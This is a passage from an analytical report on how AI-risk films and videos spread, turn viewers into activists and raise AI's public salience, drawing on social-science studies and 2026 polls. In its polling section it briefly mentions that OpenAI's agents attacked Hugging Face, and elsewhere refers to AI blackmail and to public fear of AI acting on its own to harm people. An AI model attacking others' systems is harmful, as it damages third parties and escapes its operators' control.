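In the best-known study of what people share, the marketing researchers Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined nearly 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones readers emailed most. Articles that provoked strong, energising emotions, such as awe, anger or anxiety, were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad articles were less likely to. AI-risk media can easily provoke both awe and anxiety, but people may have little urge to share a film that leaves them feeling only gloomy.

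The two 80,000 Hours videos suggest that people don't necessarily share the video they watch most attentively. Viewers of the MechaHitler video watched 35% of it on average, compared with 29% for AI 2027, and a higher proportion of them clicked like. But only 1.1% of its traffic, about 30,000 views, came from outside YouTube, compared with 4%, or 356,000 views, for AI 2027.

The team guessed that the AI 2027 video was easier to share and did better in group chats and on social media. They also thought the MechaHitler video trailed off in its second half and had a weaker emotional climax. This fits Berger and Milkman's findings, but two videos on different subjects can't show which difference mattered.

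Traffic from outside YouTube is also a poor measure of sharing between friends. It includes people who clicked a link in the 80,000 Hours newsletter but leaves out anyone who heard about a video at work and then searched for it on YouTube. If people mostly recommend a video in conversation, it could therefore look as though nobody shared it.

### Why a share is weak evidence of learning

People often share links without opening them, though campaigners like to report shares because sharing seems to take more commitment than watching. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that people shared the link without clicking on it first about 75% of the time. At that rate, if 1,000 people shared an article about AI risk, only about 250 would have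 opened it, and some of those would have stopped reading after a paragraph.

People were more likely to share political links unopened when the content was extreme or matched their own politics, and partisans did this more than politically neutral users. In PsyPost's *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, Sundar said that people seemed to glance at the headline and short description before passing a link on. Sharing an unopened link may show that a person liked the headline or wanted friends to know which side they were on, but it isn't evidence that they learned anything from the article.

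The 75% figure comes from totals, so the researchers could not follow individual users. Euronews (2024) noted that a few hyperactive partisan accounts may have driven part of the pattern, and that some people may have read the story on another platform before sharing it. The true share of links shared unread is therefore probably below 75%, though nobody knows by how much. The study covered links on Facebook, and people may treat a half-hour video in a family group chat differently.

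People who don't open a link see only its title. When Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of his video, he changed the whole message for anyone who scrolled past the link, because they would not have seen any qualification in the video itself. False stories also spread through unopened links. Penn State, Sundar's university, reported that fact-checkers had identified 2,969 links as false and that users had shared those links more than 41 million times without clicking on them.

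Sundar suggested that platforms add a small obstacle before people can share a link they haven't opened. This would probably reduce a campaign's share count, but each remaining share would be better evidence that somebody had looked at the material.

### News, science fiction and talk about AI

Talking about AI with friends may make people more or less worried, depending on what they already have in mind. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn, for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how often people followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues. They also measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about its development, public funding for research and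 whether to ban it.

People who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI over the six months than those who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points. Talking about technology did not predict any change by itself, but it did in combination with other media, as these estimates of support in the autumn show.

| Group | Never or rarely talked about technology | Talked about it regularly |
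|---|---|---|
| Followed technology news least | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| Followed technology news most | 2.36 | 2.70 |
| Did not watch science fiction | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Watched science fiction regularly | 2.65 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that conversation reinforces whatever impressions people bring to it. In a sample of 114 news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, so people who followed the news had mostly favourable material to discuss. Science fiction fans had stories about killer robots to discuss. When the researchers asked people what first came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*.

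This fits the laboratory finding that discussion can amplify a programme's message, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Adding the combinations of news, science fiction and talk to the statistical model explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in people's opinions. The figure of 1.77 describes people who both watched science fiction and talked about technology nearly every day, probably a small group. The researchers did not assign anyone to have conversations, and they asked about new technology in general, so these people may not have been talking about AI at all.

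The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. If news about AI is now more negative, the same process could make people who follow and discuss the news less favourable towards AI, but this prediction from the theory needs its own test.

The researchers also asked whether people learned about technology from documentaries, podcasts and social media, and reported in the study's notes that none of these predicted support for AI. A film about AI risk could still have an effect. Most of what people watched or heard in 2020 presumably wasn't about the dangers of AI, and the effects of favourable and unfavourable programmes could have cancelled each other out.

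### Asking five friends

When *The AI Doc* reached Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology asked its supporters to watch the film and "share it with five people". How much a request like this adds depends on how many new viewers each viewer brings in:

**new viewers per viewer = people asked × share of them who watch and then ask others**

Suppose that every viewer asks five people, and 5% of those watch the film and ask five more. Each viewer then brings in 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 new viewers. If 100,000 people see the film at first, they bring in 25,000. Those bring in 6,250, who bring in about 1,560, and the chain soon dies out. The total follows from a standard formula:

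**final audience = first audience ÷ (1 − new viewers per viewer)**

The total audience here is 100,000 ÷ 0.75, or about 133,000, 1.33 times the first audience. The Center for Humane Technology gave no figure for how many people accept such invitations. The 5% rate is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to that rate.

| Share who watch and then ask five others | New viewers per viewer | Final audience, as a multiple of the first |
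|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 19% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 20% or more | 1 or more | No limit in the model |

A film can sustain its spread through sharing if each viewer brings in an average of one new viewer. With a higher average, each round of viewers is larger than the last until the film starts to run out of people who haven't seen it. If the average is below one, the rounds shrink and the campaign has to keep finding viewers by other means. When each viewer asks five people to watch, 20% of those asked must watch the film and ask five more people themselves to reach the threshold. That is a high proportion for a 104-minute documentary.

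Most supporters won't contact five people, either. If only one viewer in ten does, and 5% of the people they ask watch the film, each viewer brings in an average of 0.025 others. The first 100,000 viewers then lead to only about 2,600 more. Persuading twice as many viewers to invite people would roughly double that number, and so would making the invitations twice as effective.

In this model, the number of new viewers each viewer brings in equals the share of the final audience who came through a friend, so real audience figures can provide a rough check. In the first example, about a quarter of the viewers (33,000 of 133,000) came through a friend. Even if friends had sent every visitor who came to the AI 2027 video from outside YouTube, each view would have led to about 0.04 more by that route, far below the threshold. Sharing may have had a larger effect if it led people to search for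 the video, or if early visitors made YouTube more likely to recommend it.

Real circles of friends overlap, which the model does not account for. If the nurse asks her brother, two colleagues and two old school friends, some of them will know one another, and when each of them asks five people, they will often pick somebody who has already had the same message. Each round therefore reaches fewer new people than the model predicts. Friends also tend to have similar interests and opinions, so a chain of invitations may reach most of the people already worried about AI without reaching many who aren't.

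In another respect, the model is too pessimistic, because it counts only people who watch. It leaves out people who change their minds after talking with a viewer, such as a brother who never opens the link but discusses the film over dinner.

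## How viewers become participants

People persuaded by a film, or by someone who saw it, may never write to a legislator. Most people who sympathise with a cause do nothing for it. Klandermans (2015) notes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6% to 7% of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter said they had signed a petition.

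In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people leave collective work to others, which is known as free-riding. A law that made AI safer, for example, would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, and one extra letter hardly changes its chances. People who weigh only what they would gain and give up will therefore not write one. Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist, objects that this explains why people stay at home much better than why some of them turn up. It also overlooks that people consider what others will do. Anyone who expects a small crowd has less reason to join it, so expecting low turnout helps to cause it.

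### Half a million people in The Hague

The cover of Tielen's Dutch thesis *Voordat de bom(b) valt* (2021) reproduces a poster calling people to a mass demonstration in The Hague on 29 October 1983. According to another Dutch thesis, *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*, about 550,000 people came to oppose the stationing of 48 nuclear cruise missiles at a base in Woensdrecht.

Klandermans and Dirk Oegema questioned a sample of people before the march and again afterwards. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), they divided the path to the march into four steps and counted how many people were left after each.

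| Step | Share of the whole sample | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the missiles | 74% | 74% |
| Also heard the campaign's appeal | 59% | 80% |
| Also intended to go | 10% | 17% |
| Went | 4% | 40% |

The final figure is believable, since 550,000 people were just under 4% of the roughly 14.4 million then living in the Netherlands. The conversion rates are less exact because the percentages are rounded. The last rate could be between about a third and nearly a half.

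By far the largest loss came between hearing the appeal and deciding to go, where five out of six people dropped out. The campaign had reached four-fifths of its sympathisers. Reaching the rest would have raised turnout from 4% to 5% if the later rates had stayed the same, while doubling the share who decided to go would have raised it to 8%.

The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* describes what sympathisers needed before they would join a peace march. They had to have contact with the peace movement, know other people who meant to go and be free of obstacles such as illness or work. They also had to believe the march would achieve something. They expected it to push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, but not to stop the missiles. This is useful for AI campaigners because a viewer who doubts that letters can stop superintelligence may still believe they can get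 her legislator to ask for a hearing.

About 7% of the sympathisers who heard the appeal marched (4 out of 59), which is a very good result. But the Dutch campaign opposed a single weapon and held its march on one date, in one place, in a country small enough to cross in a few hours. AI campaigns have none of these advantages, so it would be unwise to expect 7% of the people persuaded by a video to act.

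People are more likely to follow through when the act is easier. Oegema and Klandermans later studied a Dutch petition against the missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that 18.2% of those who intended to sign had changed their minds several months later, and that 14.8% of the rest never signed. About 70% of the original group therefore signed, compared with about 40% who followed through on the march. People who changed their minds tended to have a weak commitment and little support from those around them. Those who stayed willing but did not sign tended to know few others who had signed. A survey taken in a cinema foyer can't measure either group, because people change their minds or fail to act later.

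### People who can't, don't want to or were never asked

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody has asked them. Taking part requires time, money and civic skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or chairing a meeting. People learn these skills at work, in clubs and in churches, often without thinking of them as political. Taking part also requires interest in politics and some belief that it will matter.

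A documentary can increase viewers' interest and end with a general invitation to get involved, but it can't give a single parent a free evening to do so. It can make up for a lack of skills only if its makers attach something practical, such as a draft letter or a list of questions for a legislator.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how much each obstacle can matter when people already have a reason to worry. In March 1979 more than 150,000 residents temporarily left their homes. Local people then formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. According to *Micromobilization*, the sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with these aims took part in its activities. The reasons the others gave mostly fit the scheme in *Voice and Equality*, although a few could go under more than one heading.

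| Obstacle | Reasons given by people who agreed but did not take part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked them | Had not heard of the organisation (26%), never invited (8%) | 34% |
| They couldn't | Family and personal demands (18%), economic pressures (7%), issue too technical (2%) | 27% |
| They didn't want to | Against joining any group (9%), disliked its methods (6%), felt powerless (5%), thought others could do it (5%), doubted the problem was serious (4%), social pressure (2%) | 31% |
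| Other | | 8% |

A third of these people had never heard of the organisation or never been invited, despite living near the reactor. Only 4% doubted that the problem was serious, so a more frightening account of the accident would have removed very few of the obstacles. It is more comfortable to tell an interviewer that you were busy than that you left the work to your neighbours, so free-riding and powerlessness may both have been more common than 5%.

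The effect of an invitation is hard to measure because campaigners contact people they expect to agree and, as *Micromobilization* notes, those who respond tend to be the more privileged sympathisers.

### Friends, colleagues and strangers on a screen

In the Dutch study, personal ties were the strongest predictor of both hearing about the march and deciding to go, according to *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin annotated reading list on protest and social networks. Ties to friends, relatives and neighbours predicted who intended to go better than contact from a peace organisation did.

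The sociologist Doug McAdam reached a similar conclusion from 1,068 applications to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project in which volunteers, many of them students, went to Mississippi to support Black civil rights. Applicants' links to other activists were a better predictor of who went than the strength of their beliefs. Free time also mattered, as only 22% of the volunteers had full-time jobs, most of them teachers on summer break, and 2% were parents.

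In a study listed by the University of Wisconsin, Chaeyoon Lim found little evidence that strong ties, such as close friendships, are better than weak ones for recruiting activists. People who knew each other through a civic association were more effective at recruiting for protests than people with other ties. A nurse's union colleague might therefore get her to a meeting about AI more easily than her brother could.

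Personal ties work partly because friends notice who stays away. *Micromobilization* places more weight on this social pressure than on the information that friends pass on. A podcast host can ask a million people to write to their legislators, and regular listeners may trust him as they would a friend. But his request is much easier to turn down because he won't know who ignored it.

An organisation that wants personal contact on a large scale can build its own local groups or work through another organisation's. The organisers of the Montgomery bus boycott in 1955 worked through Black churches, which already had weekly meetings, collections and trusted leaders. Klandermans considers working through existing groups easier, but warns that the partner may use the campaign for its own ends, or that the partner's leaders may pull out and make it harder for members to join in. New groups take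 more effort to build but are more reliable afterwards.

### Collecting letters or training organisers

Campaigns also differ in what they do with people who agree to help. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared health and environmental associations that had strong records of involving people with others that had weaker ones. Some mainly practised what she calls mobilising, which means finding large numbers of people already willing to do something small and making it as easy as possible, for example with a form that sends a ready-made email. Others practised organising, which means teaching people to plan, giving them real responsibility and expecting them to recruit others. The most active associations did both.

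In a hypothetical example, one campaign gets 1,000 people to send one email each. Another spends the same money training 20 people, each of whom starts a group of ten that writes once a month. The groups send 200 letters a month, so they match the first campaign's total after five months and pass it in the sixth. They also give the campaign people it can send to a public meeting at short notice. But if half of the trainees give up after the first month, matching that total takes nine months, and the vote may be over by then.

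Han's comparison does not prove that training caused the difference, because a branch in a lively town may attract plenty of volunteers and also have enough people free to train them. Her research is still relevant to a decision that makers of AI films tend to leave until late, which is how to follow up with interested viewers. A film can give a campaign thousands of names, but somebody has to call those people, and this costs money long after the premiere.

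### Fear and something to do about it

Warnings about AI are often meant to frighten, and psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mainly about health. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known theory of how people respond to such messages, the extended parallel process model. It describes two judgments people make when they encounter a warning.

Viewers first judge how bad the threatened harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they pay no further attention. If it seems large, they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. They deal with the danger if they believe both, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

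Suppose a film convinces a viewer that AI could kill her children, then ends with a list of powerful companies that nobody seems able to control. According to Witte's model, she may well protect herself by deciding that the threat is hype. If the same film ended with a bill, a date and her legislator's phone number, she would be more likely to call.

Meta-analyses support the advice to include an action in frightening messages more firmly than they support the prediction that messages without one lead to avoidance. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move somebody from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do, but those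 that didn't still had a positive effect on average. The researchers found no conditions in which fear made people do the opposite of what the message recommended.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had applied stricter criteria in *Threatening Communication* (2013), using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Very few experiments met the criteria, so the estimate is imprecise. Part of the disagreement probably comes from which outcomes each team counted, because attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour, as with *The Day After*. A frightening AI film with no practical advice probably won't backfire on most viewers, but it may leave them worried and inactive.

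All of this evidence needs adjusting for politics. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk whatever other smokers do, but one person's letter about AI is useful only if many others write too. The viewer has to believe that people like her can succeed together, which is different from being confident that she can fill in a form.

Anger may serve a political campaign better than fear. Klandermans treats fear as holding people back and anger as leading them to protest. In three surveys of migrants by Klandermans and colleagues, people who felt effective were angrier and less afraid, and angrier people were more likely to take part. Each survey had only 80 to 126 respondents, according to the University of Wisconsin list. The results are correlational, so taking part might itself make people feel effective. If the pattern holds for AI, a programme about a company that broke a safety promise could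 prompt more letters than one about extinction, even if it frightened people less.

### Whether a small act leads to a bigger one

Campaigners often defend easy requests on the grounds that somebody who signs a petition today may come to a meeting next month and organise one next year. *Micromobilization* describes a roughly similar progression, from meetings to riskier acts such as civil disobedience. However, a history of committed activists leaves out people who signed a petition and did nothing more.

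Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested what happens after a first small act in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). In one experiment, they offered people at a university a free poppy, the symbol that Canadians wear to remember their war dead. Some put it on openly, and others received it in an envelope. When a fundraiser then asked for a donation to veterans, people with the hidden poppy gave more. Those who wore the poppy openly did not give reliably more than people who had received none.

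The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, which leaves them less reason to do more. A private gesture, they argue, makes people think about whether the cause matches their values, and they then want to behave consistently. Whether the first act was public mattered less for people who already felt closely connected to the cause.

For an AI campaign, this would favour starting with a private act, such as emailing a legislator, over a public one, such as adding a badge to a social media profile. But public gestures can also start conversations and convince others that the crowd will be large, which matters if people stay at home when they expect few to come. The experiments did not measure these effects. They also tested only one further request, soon after the first, so they can't show how a year of small acts affects someone.

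*The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich, analysed nearly three years of records from a Facebook group for Save Darfur, a campaign against mass killing in Sudan. Of the group's 1.2 million members, about 72% recruited nobody and 99.8% never gave money through it, which leaves roughly one donor for every 400 members. That happens to be close to Jacobsen's estimate of one extra carbon offset for every 420 people who saw *An Inconvenient Truth*.

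The researchers concluded that Facebook had created an illusion of activism. This is a fair warning against treating a membership total as a measure of commitment, but it doesn't show that joining put people off giving. Nobody knows what the same people would have done without the group. Most might have given nothing anyway, and some may have donated or protested elsewhere. Only an experiment like the one with the poppies can show whether the first act made the next one more or less likely.

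### What AI campaigns ask their viewers to do

*The AI Doc* gives viewers several ways to get involved. The Center for Humane Technology offers them a discussion guide and a report called *The AI Roadmap*, which sets out seven principles, including a duty of care for AI companies and international limits on AI. It also invites them to join the Human Movement, a campaign meant to give ordinary people a say in decisions about AI. The film has a separate action site that asks people to sign a demand for a part in those decisions.

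In Han's terms, a list of names is mobilising, while the discussion guide is closer to organising because somebody has to invite the others, run the conversation and perhaps suggest another meeting. The Center for Humane Technology also names 17 allies, including a youth alliance, a Buddhist group and an organisation that campaigns for children. These groups could supply the personal contact that a cinema audience lacks if they urge their own members to take part, but being named on a web page doesn't show that they have done so.

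The centre gives no figures for downloads or new members alongside these invitations, so outsiders can't calculate how many viewers took them up. Earlier films are a poor guide, because their audiences don't closely resemble this one and they produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 30. About 106,000 people saw *The AI Doc* in its first two weeks in cinemas. About 250 of them would have acted at the rate of Jacobsen's offset buyers, and about 8,500 at the rate of Howell's Edinburgh audience, 8% of whom sent a message to a politician.

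Viewers also have to hear the request. On his programme Doom Debates, Liron Shapira interviewed Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper, one of the producers of *The AI Doc*, about the film. They began discussing the action site almost 80 minutes into the episode. One creator reported that people watched 12% of his podcasts on average, and at that rate most of an audience would probably have left long before then. The written description put the link near the top, but that helps only people who read it. Shapira worried in the interview that people agree with such conversations and leave with something to think about, but that the feeling then "kind of dissipates".

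ControlAI has better figures because it asks people to take actions it can count. Its online tools help the public contact politicians and journalists. lgonza (2026) and a co-writer reported that its mailing list had passed 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain and the rest in the United States, and that British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. Both writers declared a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI.

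These figures imply about one email for every five British subscribers. That means 20% of subscribers wrote if each writer sent one email, but only 5% if each sent four. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on the share of subscribers who wrote, unless the total number of emails was well above 10,000. It is not the share of ControlAI's video viewers who wrote. Some people may also have joined the list by using the tool, in which case they didn't subscribe first and write later.

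British environmental campaigns are a useful comparison for ControlAI. According to lgonza, Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters in 2023 and 2024, and the project led to 10,315 emails to election candidates, or about one for every 22 pledges. ControlAI got more emails per name on its mailing list, though joining a list about AI is a different commitment from pledging to vote with the climate in mind. In absolute numbers, it is still far behind the largest of these campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for which about 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament. The Big Ask started in 2005 with the help of the singer Thom Yorke and more than 100 allied organisations, whose members it could draw on, and most people in Britain already accepted by then that climate change was a problem. lgonza estimated that only five to ten politicians had signed ControlAI's statement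 because of subscribers' emails.

For 80,000 Hours, the easiest step to count is subscribing to its YouTube channel. Its AI 2027 video brought in about 197,000 new subscribers and its MechaHitler video about 50,000, roughly 2% of views in both cases. More people liked the videos (about 4% and 6%), and about 0.5% left a comment.

A subscriber has shown interest and will probably see more of the channel's videos. But subscribing takes one click, and some people do it because they enjoy the presenter. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had no good data on whether its videos changed anyone's behaviour. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do. This is a problem of strategy as well as measurement, since nobody can count how many viewers took a step that the presenter never suggested.

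The reader from an animal welfare group suggested choosing a goal before deciding what to ask of viewers. If the goal is public discussion, the presenter could ask viewers to post their questions and worries. If the goal is contact with legislators, the script should prepare viewers for that from the start. Her advice fits the research on fear appeals, which supports presenting a practical request with the warning rather than adding it in the last ten seconds.

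### Why a survey of members can't give a conversion rate

An AI-risk group could ask its members how they first heard of the subject. The answers would help it to see which programmes its members remember, but they couldn't show how good any programme is at turning viewers into members:

**conversion rate = members who came through the video ÷ everyone who watched it**

Suppose a group surveys its 1,000 members and 300 say the same YouTube video led them to join. That is 0.3% of viewers if 100,000 people watched the video, but 0.003% if 10 million did. The survey result is 30% in both cases because it leaves out viewers who didn't join.

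The same gap can make a weak route look strong. If members told 1,000 friends about AI risk and 100 of them joined, that one-in-ten rate would be far better than the video's. But the video would seem three times as effective if we counted only how many members first heard about AI risk from each source.

The number of viewers would let us calculate what share of them joined, but it would not show that the video caused them to join. Some members would have joined without the video, and others may have watched it because a member sent it to them. The survey also leaves out people who joined and soon left, so its results can miss a programme that attracts short-lived enthusiasm.

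Members may also misremember why they joined. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women who had joined a movement. Many said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met other participants. Only eight had become involved on their own initiative. A member who credits a documentary may have seen it after a friend had already started taking her to meetings.

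The high weight Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's audience has the same weakness, because it relied on people who said Miles's videos helped bring them into AI safety. Their accounts may well be true, but they leave out viewers who never got involved.

A separate sign-up link for each video would let a group estimate what share of its viewers became members, though it would miss people who joined later by searching for the group's name. To measure the effect of a request, campaigners would have to choose at random who receives it. ControlAI could do this fairly easily with its mailing list, by asking only a random half of its roughly 50,000 British subscribers to write to their member of parliament in a given month and comparing the number of letters from each half.

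## How media attention makes a technology risk a public issue

Most people will never write to a legislator about AI, but they may still come to rank it among the country's main problems. A campaign that achieves this has raised the issue's salience without recruiting anybody. Researchers have good evidence that news coverage can raise salience, but they disagree about whether it also turns people against a technology. Polls on AI suggest that salience and opposition don't always change together.

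### Voters in Chapel Hill, viewers in New Haven

During the 1968 presidential campaign, the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention news outlets serving the town gave to five issues, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. The voters' ranking of the five issues was almost the same as the ranking by news attention, with a correlation above 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match).

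McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 and gave agenda-setting its name. But five issues are very few for a correlation, and the correlation doesn't show that coverage caused voters' concerns. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about. An event such as a riot can also independently lead editors to cover an issue and voters to worry about it.

Ray Funkhouser examined that last possibility in 1973 by comparing 1960s magazine coverage with opinion polls and with statistics on the problems themselves. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus protests and city riots peaked a year or more before the events did, and the public's priorities followed the coverage more closely than they did the statistics. So voters and editors were probably not just reacting to the same events, though editors could still have been following voters.

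Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder edited television newscasts to test whether coverage changes which problems people consider important. For experiments published in 1982, they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to take part on six consecutive days. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first and last days. On the four days in between, they watched an edited newscast that they believed was the previous evening's national broadcast. In one experiment, a random group saw added stories about weaknesses in America's defences. This group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards. The ranking did not change among people who saw newscasts without those stories.

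In another experiment, each group saw extra stories about a different problem. Pollution rose from fifth to second in viewers' rankings, and defence rose from sixth to fourth. Inflation did not rise, because it was already near the top.

Fewer than 100 people took part in the two experiments. The measure of importance also included whether participants thought the government should do more about a problem, so it mixed salience with support for action. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the results can't be explained by the news covering what viewers already cared about.

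Iyengar and Kinder ran more of these experiments for their book *News That Matters* (1987) and found the largest effects among people who took little interest in politics. Stories about one suffering person raised a problem's perceived importance no more than drier reports did, and sometimes less, although filmmakers often assume that a personal story is the best way to get people to care about an issue. Such stories may still hold an audience better.

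Coverage probably matters most for problems that people can't judge from their own lives, as Harold Zucker argued in 1978. Anyone who buys food knows about inflation without watching the news. Most people can't tell from daily life whether AI companies are losing control of their systems, so the media should have more influence over how important that risk seems than over how important a nearby data centre seems.

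### Whether coverage breeds opposition

The American sociologist Allan Mazur went further than agenda-setting theory and proposed that more coverage of a disputed technology raises opposition to it, even if the coverage is balanced or favourable. He reasoned that most people don't follow the details of such disputes. They notice that experts disagree about whether a reactor is safe, for example, and opposing it seems like the cautious choice.

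In *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies* (1981), Mazur compared the amount of news coverage with opinion polls. In his best-known case, nuclear power, coverage and public opposition both rose sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. In the following months, coverage fell and opposition partly subsided, although people had not forgotten the accident. Mazur took this as a sign that the amount of coverage itself influenced opinion.

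The case is weaker than it seems because most of that coverage described a frightening accident, so the coverage became more alarming as it increased. Opposition may have fallen later simply because the scare faded, as scares usually do. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter argued in the 1980s that tone mattered, since journalists were more sceptical of nuclear power than scientists were and their reporting reflected this.

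William Gamson and Andre Modigliani emphasized framing more. They traced how American media had presented nuclear power since 1945 and found that for years journalists mostly described it as progress, and few people opposed it. Mazur's defenders can fairly reply that his hypothesis applies only to disputed technologies, and few people disputed nuclear power in the 1950s. But this restriction makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers often rely on heavy coverage to tell that a dispute exists.

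Two AI studies described earlier, the mock-article experiment and the survey by Brewer and colleagues, also suggest that tone matters, because favourable coverage went with more favourable views. But Mazur's claim was about a long public argument, and neither study reproduced one.

### Attention that rises and falls

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, with the American environmental movement as his main example. For years, only specialists care about a problem. Then something dramatic alarms the public, who at first feel confident that the country can fix the problem. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue replaces it in the news. Attention settles below its peak but above its starting level, and agencies that the government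 created at the peak keep operating.

Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt only a minority, arise from something that benefits many or powerful people, and soon stop being exciting. AI currently fits the first two conditions fairly well. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

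People also seem to have begun considering what they would have to give up to solve the problem. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries.

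The last condition fits less well, since AI keeps producing new events. By October 2026, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 cases that year in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Each one could renew alarm, but people can also get used to a steady run of incidents, and later ones may get no coverage. The count is also a poor measure of events independent of the media, because many of the database's sources are newspaper articles. More reporting could raise the count even if AI systems were no more dangerous.

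Worry about extinction from AI has already fallen and risen once. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov later reported an increase since March 2025. The question came third in the 2023 poll, so the two before it may have affected the answers. If the decline was real, concern first faded much as Downs would have predicted, but it soon rose again.

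### AI in the polls up to October 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* has the longest series of survey data on concern about AI. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was making AI a regular news story, and has barely changed since. The small rise since 2025 could be chance, since the June survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

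The overall share of adults who were more concerned stayed flat, but among those under 30 it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% now.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found little change in whether Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March. In the six months between, *The AI Doc* played in cinemas and came out on streaming services, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. If Mazur were right about AI, the coverage during those months should have raised the share of people expecting harm.

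Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful polling series on AI regulation and AI's priority as an issue. Navigator, a polling project aligned with American progressives, asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who include AI tripled in ten months. Gallup's question is harder because people must name the country's most important problem in their own words. Its *Most Important Problem* has no separate entry for AI, and only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in August and September.

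| What the question measures | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern: more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Concern: AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Support: want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
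| Priority: AI among the top five issues (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September | 21% in October 2026 |
| Priority: technology is the most important problem (Gallup) | 1% in August 2026 | 1% in September 2026 |

The priority people give AI has changed far more than their concern about it or their support for regulating it, as agenda-setting theory predicts. A majority was already worried and wanted rules before the events of 2026, and more of those people may now consider the subject urgent. AI is still far from the top priority. In Navigator's October survey, it was level with crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

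The gap between Navigator's 21% and Gallup's 1% comes largely from how the questions were asked. Someone choosing five issues from a list can easily include AI, even if they would never have thought of it unprompted. Campaigners and their opponents can each quote only the figure that suits them, making AI look like either a leading issue or one that nobody cares about. The trend in either poll is more informative than the level, provided the pollster keeps asking the same question.

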